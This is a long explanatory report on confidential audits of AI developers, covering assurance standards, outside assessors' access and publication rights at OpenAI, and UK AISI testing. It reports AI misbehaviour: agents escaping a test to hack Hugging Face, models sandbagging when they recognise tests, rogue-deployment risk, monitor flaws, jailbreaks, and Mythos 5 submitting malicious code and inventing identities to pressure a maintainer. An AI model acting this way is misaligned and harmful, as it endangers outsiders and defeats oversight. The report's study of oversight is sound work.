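# Can the Public Trust Confidential Audits of AI Developers' Safety Practices?

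## What is a confidential audit of an AI developer?

In a confidential audit of an AI developer, an outside auditor examines how a company that trains the most capable AI models manages safety and security. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are two such companies. The auditor may test models, read internal records and question staff. The public doesn't see the full report, only a summary, a redacted version, or nothing.

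The term "audit" comes from accountancy, where auditors read a company's private books and give an opinion on them. Its use in AI is recent and loose. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was not yet a standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves, so the terms need to be defined first.

### Audits and their neighbours

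People most often confuse an audit with an evaluation. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do: whether it can find a flaw in a web server, say, or whether it misleads users when honesty would cost it a reward. An audit is a check on a statement, or a check against a standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, in order to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the standards that apply to it. (They use "evaluation" more broadly than here, for any measurement of a model or of the organisation behind it.)

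Suppose a developer states that no unreleased model runs inside the company without monitoring. To check this, someone has to look at the logs, find out which machines the monitoring covers, and ask engineers what they do when they are in a hurry. Tests of the model can't show whether the claim is true.

An audit often includes evaluations, and its findings become outdated at different rates. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that findings about a model's behaviour become outdated fastest, because attackers find new ways around safeguards and developers keep changing the models. Findings about who may approve a release or who can overrule a safety committee last longer.

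Internal audit checks a company's own controls and reports directly to its board of directors. A company can staff it with employees or hire an outside firm. By design, internal auditors have unrestricted access to the company's information, which few outsiders get. But the public benefits from their work only if the board acts on it.

A developer also writes a safety report about itself, often called a "system card", when it releases a model. It has inside knowledge, but it also has a product to sell. Brundage and colleagues contrast this with the usual position of outsiders, who may have no conflict of interest but cannot see enough to judge the risk. An audit is meant to combine the insider's view with the outsider's independence. Several of the paper's many contributors have a stake in this idea because they work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that review developers,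 but the gap they describe is real.

A government inspection differs from all of these because the inspector has a legal right to enter. An auditor gets access because the company agreed to the audit or because a rule required it to hire an auditor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models but is not an inspectorate. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses that AISI is not a regulator and works through voluntary cooperation. According to the report, this does not guarantee AISI access to new models before release, or any action when AISI and the company disagree about safety.

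### Four questions to ask of any review

Labels matter less than terms, and four questions bring out most of the terms that count:

- Who chose the reviewer, and who pays?
- What may the reviewer see, and whom may they talk to?
- Who reads the full report?
- What does the public get told?

OpenAI's programme of November 2026 shows the questions at work. The company announced that four research organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) would assess its models and safeguards, some of them as embedded assessors, meaning outsiders who work inside the developer for weeks or months. OpenAI chose the four. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), it also gets to approve the individual members of the teams in many cases. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

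ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to provide model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with engineers, depending on what each assessment needs. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four firms seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

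Who reads the findings varies within the programme. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though ITPro reports that Goodfire will also publish its findings. So readers can't answer any of the four questions just from knowing that OpenAI has independent assessors.

### Why a report stays secret, and what comes out

A report can stay secret on three grounds, and the practical difference between them is who can lift the secrecy.

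Audits of AI developers are most often confidential because of a contract. The developer grants access, the reviewer signs a nondisclosure agreement, and the two can agree at any time to publish. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant deep access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An outsider may therefore not know the findings or the terms that kept them confidential.

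A statute can also require confidentiality. It might oblige a developer to file a risk report with a regulator and forbid the regulator's staff to release it. Even if the developer and the official were both willing to publish the report, they couldn't do so unless the law allowed it. Governments can also classify results as state secrets. A government laboratory that tests whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent may mark the results secret, so that only people with security clearance may read them. One report can be confidential on more than one ground, for example when a contract covers the main text and an annex is classified.

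What reaches the public takes one of four forms. The examples in the table are invented.

| Output | Invented example | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A laboratory tests a model for a developer, and neither side ever mentions it | Not even that a review took place |
| One-line conclusion | "An outside firm reviewed our security and found no significant weaknesses" | That a review took place, and the developer's version of the result |
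| Redacted report | Forty pages, six of them blacked out, including the part on how testers got past the model's filters | Most of the method and reasoning, but not whether the missing pages would change the verdict |
| Full report | All forty pages, with the auditor's name and the terms of the contract | Everything the auditor wrote, though not the logs and interviews behind it |

The last row is not strictly a confidential audit, because the report is published. It is in the table because the evidence usually still stays inside the company, so readers have to trust the auditor's account of it.

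A redacted report raises the question of who decides what to remove. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting outside evaluators into the company with the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but it could not remove a finding merely because it was unflattering. That rule is sensible, but a reader who sees a blacked-out paragraph would have no way to check whether Anthropic had followed it.

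### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have precise terms for how much an audit supports its conclusion. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets out these terms for subjects other than past financial results. The standard can cover very different subjects. For example, *Assurance opinions on ESG metrics under ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, applies it to companies' environmental and social figures. The standard is still in use, and IAASB (2026) made narrow amendments on the use of outside experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

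An assurance engagement under the standard involves a responsible party (here the developer), a practitioner (the auditor), and intended users, who are whoever the practitioner expects to use the report. The practitioner gathers evidence and gives a written conclusion on whether some information is materially misstated when measured against stated criteria. Misstatements include omissions, so a developer that lists three safety tests but leaves out a fourth that went badly may have made a misstatement even if everything it wrote is true.

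The IAASB defines both levels of assurance in terms of engagement risk, which is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong.

In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and then states a positive opinion. An opinion on a developer's security claim might read, "In our opinion, the company's statement that no single employee can copy the model is correct in all material respects."

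In a limited assurance engagement the auditor does less, accepts a greater risk, and words the conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially wrong." The level still has to be meaningful, which the IAASB explains as likely to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". That is a low floor. The definitions attach no percentage to either level, and limited assurance can stretch from just above that floor to just below reasonable assurance. A reader who learns only that an auditor gave "limited assurance", and cannot see the list of procedures, does not know where in that stretch the work fell. (Brundage and colleagues propose a separate four-step scale for AI.)

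The definition excludes much useful outside work, including consulting and engagements in which the client and the reviewer agree on a list of procedures and the reviewer reports the results without an overall conclusion. A developer that pays a laboratory to run ten named tests and report the scores has bought something close to the second kind. The scores may be excellent evidence, but the laboratory has not given an opinion on whether the developer's safety claims are true.

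The definition of intended users doesn't require them to include the public. An auditor could do good work at the reasonable assurance level, address the report to five directors, and fully comply with the standard. Accountants therefore also distinguish reports by their readership. The clearest example is System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, which companies commission to show customers that they look after data properly. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the professional standards for these reports.

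A SOC 2 report is restricted-use. According to Schellman, a firm that carries out these audits, the report specifies its intended readers, who are the company's leadership, existing customers, the customers' auditors and sometimes prospective customers. All of them may have to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The report is restricted partly because readers should know enough about the service and the limits of its controls to understand it. A SOC 3 report is general-use, so the company may give it to anyone. KPMG describes the SOC 3 report as short and the SOC 2 report as detailed. The sample SOC 3 report from AICPA & CIMA (2023) contains management's assertion, a description of the system's boundaries, the main commitments to customers, and the auditor's report.

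Accountants already run a system in which specialists read a long private report and everyone else reads a short public one. AI developers take part in this system. Gomez and colleagues note that developers hold SOC 2 and similar certifications, which cover matters such as security and availability, and usually disclose them on web pages called trust centres. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at AI developers extends to company-wide governance or to whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Most of the public argument is about these two subjects.

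### Assurance and credibility

Assurance, as used so far, is how much justified confidence an audit gives in the claim it examined. Credibility is whether someone who cannot read the report has good grounds to believe what others say about it. An audit can have either one without the other.

Suppose an AI developer called Marlow claims that no single employee can copy its best model out of the company. Marlow hires a security firm to check. Eight specialists spend five months there, reading the code, interviewing sixty people and repeatedly trying to steal the model. They fail, and write a two-hundred-page report explaining why. Under the contract, Marlow owns the report and may not name the firm. It publishes one sentence: "Independent experts have confirmed that our models are secure." The audit gives Marlow's board strong assurance but gives the public almost none, because a developer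 that had only paid a friendly consultant for an afternoon's conversation could have published the same sentence.

Suppose a regulator picks a different firm and pays it from a levy on the whole industry. Two people visit for two days. They read the written security policy, talk to one manager, and sign a public statement that lists those steps and concludes that nothing they saw contradicted the claim. The detailed notes stay secret, but an official with no tie to Marlow reads them and publicly confirms that the statement is fair. An outsider has good reason to believe the statement, but it is weak evidence for the claim, because a two-day visit like this would not uncover an engineer who had found a way around the policy.

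The complaints about OpenAI's assessors concern both assurance and credibility. The assessors' lack of access to internal messages weakens assurance, because they may miss what employees tell one another. OpenAI's say over who sits on the teams affects credibility more, because even if the people it approves are excellent and entirely frank, an outsider could not tell. Fixing one problem would not fix the other. If OpenAI opened its message archive, the assessors would know more, but the public would have about the same reasons to trust them as before.

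### Why demand rose in 2026

Outside review of AI developers was a specialist subject until the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was running an internal test of the hacking ability of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human involvement. The agents, built on OpenAI's models, escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose models were behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the models were its own, including one it had not released.

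OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an analysis the same day, which OpenAI had asked them to limit to seven days in July.

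*Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament by the UK's minister for AI, listed Anthropic and AISI alongside OpenAI as organisations that had reported incidents (Narayan, 2026). He said that all the incidents arose in testing or development environments, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that existing security practice together with comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". That last point strengthens the case for audits in particular. The developers were already running evaluations, and the incidents happened during that work. An auditor can check how a company runs its evaluations, including whether the test environment is sealed and whether anyone is monitoring it.

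Politicians and executives drew similar conclusions within weeks. On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the minister to ask whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Amodei proposed outside evaluators on 12 September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that month to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI has since tied its November programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

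In Britain, calls for independent checks on AI developers have moved towards making them compulsory. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims as one of ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The committee wants a new regulator with legal power to require such verification, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that he would seek international agreement to let independent experts check how developers manage their risks, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*.

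## What have outside reviewers at AI companies been allowed to see and publish?

Outside reviewers mostly work at AI developers by invitation, so what they can see and publish depends on what each developer agrees to. In 2025 they typically tested a model shortly before its release. By the end of 2026 a few of them were working inside OpenAI's offices. Reviewers' rights to publish expanded more slowly than their access, and in one case those rights became narrower.

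### Tests before release in 2025

OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with private laboratories such as METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the candidates for release. OpenAI reported their findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to judge what was relevant.

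OpenAI's contracts with outside testers gave the company control over what they could publish. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, November 2025) includes excerpts from these contracts. Testers signed nondisclosure agreements and could use their results in research and academic papers only after OpenAI had reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI says it reviews such texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after this review. Outsiders can't tell whether other reports were submitted for review but never published.

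These contracts defined "confidential information" to include the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Under that wording, a tester that thought its terms were too strict could not have quoted them in public. The excerpts vary, and one lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on model versions OpenAI has already released to the public.

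OpenAI offers all its outside testers payment or free use of its models. Some decline, and OpenAI says no payment depends on the results. That rules out paying for favorable results, but a tester that hopes to get access to the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

These testers mainly had access to models. For GPT-5, OpenAI also gave them versions with fewer safeguards and some of its internal test results. Several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which helped them notice when a model was deliberately underperforming because it had recognised a test. But a tester with all this access would still learn little about how OpenAI's staff behaved.

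For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained a copy for harmful purposes to find out how far a malicious user could get. It asked outsiders to criticise the method rather than repeat the expensive experiment, then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers could see where the outsiders and the company disagreed, though not the raw results. OpenAI could do the same in later reviews without new access or new laws.

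Sometimes a tester gives no verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the models it has examined, includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, with a note that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment". From this the public learns that Apollo looked at a checkpoint and gave no opinion, but almost nothing about the model. In a larger review that began the same month, the public might not have learned even that much.

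### One report on four companies

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether the AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including raw chains of thought, and private information on how the company used and monitored AI. METR published its results in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), concluding that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

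METR's review was closer to an audit than the tests of 2025 because METR examined each company at a point in time, whether or not the company was about to release anything. Some of the evidence came from a separate exercise in which a red team, a group that plays the attacker, worked inside Anthropic. A member of Anthropic's staff had started that collaboration.

METR wrote a private report for each of four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report on all four. The companies had no right to approve the public text. As a courtesy, METR sent them a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on arrangements that required it to submit certain reports for approval.

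METR also described weaknesses in its process. A company could withdraw without the public finding out. It could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with developers affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions during it.

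A commenter on METR's post argued from these admissions that companies could exit silently at any time, that METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and that it held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR's post supports the claim about redactions in almost the same words. The claim about exits is overstated, because a company could leave silently only until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report.

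The charge about unflattering claims is harder to settle. METR says it sometimes left out such claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the assessment. Those are ordinary editorial reasons, but METR gives them in a paragraph about how its relationships with companies affected its work, and in the next sentence it says it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. So the commenter's reading is uncharitable, but it has some basis.

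METR names four participants, but a company could have left without public disclosure. That option makes the report harder to interpret even if no company used it, because a reader can't tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked its private report and left.

METR wrote this report's conclusions and no company could veto them, but each company decided which of its own facts METR could cite in support. Critics also complain that companies have editorial control over METR's work with developers, and for this report they are partly right, but only about the evidence. METR published a redaction statement saying that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also says that several "interesting pieces of color" were removed without a note because it didn't think they were important enough, which it describes as a subjective judgment call.

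### Two reviews at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. They were due to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days, according to Mother Jones. METR and Redwood said the return visits were meant to address gaps in the data behind earlier drafts. The researchers couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

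Three people could not read everything the agents had written in a week. The investigators acknowledged that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, and that these agents have significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote on X that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study". That criticism is fair, but the magazine could make it only because the investigators had described the limits of their work. The limited time on site and the reliance on AI agents both make the findings less reliable, and the investigators' disclosures let readers judge roughly how much less.

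A second review overlapped with this one but had a different purpose. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to try out an embedded evaluation. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

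OpenAI received a full 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose those redactions. METR had more freedom to describe what was removed in its May report on the four developers, where it could tell readers whether the missing material mattered. The pilot did give METR more access to OpenAI's systems than it had in a pre-release test.

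Security is a good reason to withhold much of those 61 pages, since they describe weaknesses in a working defence. Reuters reported that companies also worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Neither reason justifies barring a reviewer from saying that a passage is missing and whether it changes the conclusions. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

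### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessments deal mainly with alignment, or whether a model does what its developer intends. The table lists what each group will study and what OpenAI has offered it.

| Assessor | Subject | Material from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour, selected researchers |
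| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

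According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's work is the closest to an audit in the strict sense, because it will check four stated claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. METR will search for failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote is narrower than what METR had proposed. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring, if the two can agree on the scope.

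Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This could be a sign of Goodfire's independence or of how close the two companies are.

Mowshowitz's most important criticism is that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will study models, training and tests, and their findings may well be valuable. But none of the assessments would cover, for example, a manager skipping a required review before a launch.

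Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each person and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

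If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which ranks above the managers whose work Transluce is reviewing. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. It is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though Transluce describes it as independent, and outsiders have to trust that it is diligent.

### What the assessors may publish

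Each assessor can publish its findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information. The redaction terms are better than in the summer pilot. Apollo Research says, in disclosure terms quoted by thezvi, that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can no longer judge for themselves. It will write two reports, each covering its methods, limitations and the questions Apollo could not assess. Apollo calls the right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the deal.

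Suppose Apollo concludes that OpenAI's safeguards would probably catch a model that tried to deceive its developer, and OpenAI removes the three pages of test results supporting that conclusion. Apollo could write that the results were removed, that it has seen them, and that the conclusion holds or holds only weakly. Readers would still have to trust Apollo, but they would know which part of the argument they were taking on trust. METR and Redwood couldn't tell their readers that in October.

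Transluce has a similar right, but it may not publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had failed to detect deception in an unreleased model like the one in the July attack, the Safety and Security Committee would learn of it but the public would not. Most redaction rules apply to individual passages and require a reason each time, whereas this one bars in advance all findings about internal models, the kind involved in the worst known incident.

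Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from discussions with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI confirms the information in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer tells an assessor that her team switched off a monitor for a week to meet a deadline. Apollo can't publish what she said, but it can look for a gap in the monitor's logs and report any it finds. If the agreed access doesn't cover the logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, the published report might state that the company refused an attestation on a matter relevant to monitoring. Readers would know that something had come up, but not whether the monitor had been off for a week or there had been a misunderstanding.

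There's a reasonable case for the rule, since employees can be wrong or know only part of a story, and an auditor shouldn't publish gossip as a finding. Auditors in other fields also look for documents to back up what people tell them. But OpenAI controls both ways of confirming an employee's account, because it decides whether to attest to it and which records Apollo can search for proof.

OpenAI also chooses the people Apollo may talk to. Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches an assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer worried about her own managers would therefore have to let the company know she was talking to an assessor. Many would stay quiet, including some whose information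 OpenAI would have been willing to confirm. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

### Measured against the September promises

OpenAI's critics compare these terms with the "employee-like access" that Altman promised on 12 September. Transluce writes that its own arrangement "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. This is strong evidence, because Transluce signed the deal and hopes for another, so it has little reason to disparage it.

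Seven weeks before its own announcement, Apollo had argued for much more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It concludes that meaningful outside testing needs embedded evaluators with access equivalent to an employee's. The pilot Apollo accepted in November covers agreed claims, specific models and set periods, and UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step. It has gained part of what it asked for, since the access extends to training, where it had said the danger lay.

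The harshest criticism comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

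The terms that Transluce and Apollo have published support the former employees' main factual claim, though people who have just lost their jobs may not judge their former employer fairly. Mowshowitz raises a further concern. As he understands it, the apparent ground for the dismissals was improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration, and he leaves open whether OpenAI was justified. Either way, an employee who remembers the dismissals will probably hesitate to tell an embedded assessor anything that isn't plainly on the approved list.

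OpenAI's terms for Apollo contain almost the same safeguard for unflattering findings as the September proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei. The ban on results about internal-only models, which Transluce accepted, is much broader than the removal of sensitive passages that Amodei described. This comparison favors Anthropic, however, because Amodei has given only an outline, while outside groups have signed the other agreements and begun to explain them in public. Altman's broad promise gained exceptions when it was put into contracts, and Amodei's could too.

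### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI points to the lack of standards and promises deeper access later, but it also defends the access it has already granted. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote on X that the company is giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". "Employee-like" access is also a vague measure, since employees don't all have the same access. For example, OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use the main model from the July attack after the company locked it away.

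The industry hasn't agreed on a standard, but proposals already existed when OpenAI made its announcement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the research institute GovAI, works through seven design questions, including scope, duration, disclosure and what an assessor should do when a dispute can't be resolved. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. METR set out its own proposal in October and said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions under which evaluators should work, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot.

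OpenAI's programme is weaker than the GovAI proposal mainly because its assessments are short. Transluce has six weeks and Apollo has four months, and a company can prepare for a temporary assessment. GovAI also wants assessments to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and model alignment. OpenAI's first phase covers alignment at length and monitoring briefly. None of the four announced assessments focuses on security controls and permissions, even though the agents in July escaped a test environment meant to contain them.

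Some evidence supports the other half of OpenAI's reply, that access will deepen. A year earlier, its contracts required testers to get written approval before publishing anything. Now Apollo can tell the public what it wasn't allowed to examine. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information on how test results affect decisions to release them. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who called METR's scope "extremely narrow", still considers the four projects reasonable if they are a first step.

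OpenAI has not committed to a date for employee-like access, and it can decline to renew any of these agreements. Transluce's report should give the first real indication of how the arrangement works in practice. Transluce's six weeks end around mid-January 2027. The report will list the requests that OpenAI refused, so readers will be able to judge how willing the company was to give an assessor more when asked.

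## What do governments learn about AI developers in private, and what do they tell the public?

Private assessors such as METR and Transluce negotiate their access one contract at a time. A government could in principle pass a law and walk in. But in Britain, the United States and Canada, the official bodies that test AI models or look into the companies behind them have needed the developer's agreement too. For the three countries, the four questions to ask of any review have these answers:

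| | United Kingdom | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer, and who pays? | The government runs and funds AISI | The federal government runs the tests, and an intelligence agency sets the threshold for hacking ability | The AI minister turned to a government institute |
| What may the reviewer see? | Models before release, if the developer agrees | Models for up to 30 days before wider sharing, if the developer agrees | OpenAI's safety protocols, on terms still under negotiation on 30 April 2026 |
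| Who reads the full findings? | Government and the developer | Officials with clearance, plus developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The minister's office, which the institute advises |
| What does the public get told? | Some results by model name, some without names, some not at all | The presidential order on hacking tests requires no publication | Ministerial statements on progress |

### What the British institute publishes

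The British government employs AISI's testers, so they don't depend on a developer for their wages. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express, AISI had £360 million of public money and about 100 employees, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) kept most of its early results private. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two years of tests on more than 30 models, and acknowledges that the results had gone mainly to government and AI companies. AISI did publish some results, including a selection on five models in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that all five models were highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", or tricks for getting round a model's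 safety rules.

AISI has since published more results that name the model tested. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from general release because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test it, and published its findings six days after the announcement. The next month AISI reported that a newer version had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours for the same attack. A bank can use a result like that to decide how quickly to patch its systems, but the result would be much less useful if AISI withheld the model's name.

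In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI also published an account of an incident in its own tests. A later Anthropic model, Mythos 5, had tried to attack real people during an AISI hacking test in July. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. Anthropic said that the attack failed. In replications, Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI named the model and disclosed its own part in the incident, which counts in its favour. But the incident also shows that a government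 tester can put outsiders at risk, so its work needs to be checked too.

The AI Security Institute doesn't need a developer's permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, mostly omits names. It combines results into trend lines, and AISI explained that it did not mean to compare specific models or developers. AISI also withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. The public loses little by not seeing the tasks, since few readers could put them to good use, but it loses more by not seeing the names. AISI had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it had tested. Basic,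 widely available techniques worked on some recent systems, while others took experts many hours to break. AISI says the difference usually comes from how much effort a company has put into its defences, so readers can't tell from the report which companies AISI knows have made little effort.

The missing names also make good news hard to interpret. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That is a large improvement if one company made both systems, but if two companies did, the figure could partly reflect a difference in how careful they are. AISI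 warns that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse one measures.

Some findings reach only the developer. AISI's testers tell companies how they broke the safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told The New York Times that the companies then "try to fix it, report something back to us". The same article describes AISI staff getting a chatbot to give them a recipe for anthrax. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, which was sensible while the flaw was unfixed, but without the name readers can't find out whether the company has since fixed it.

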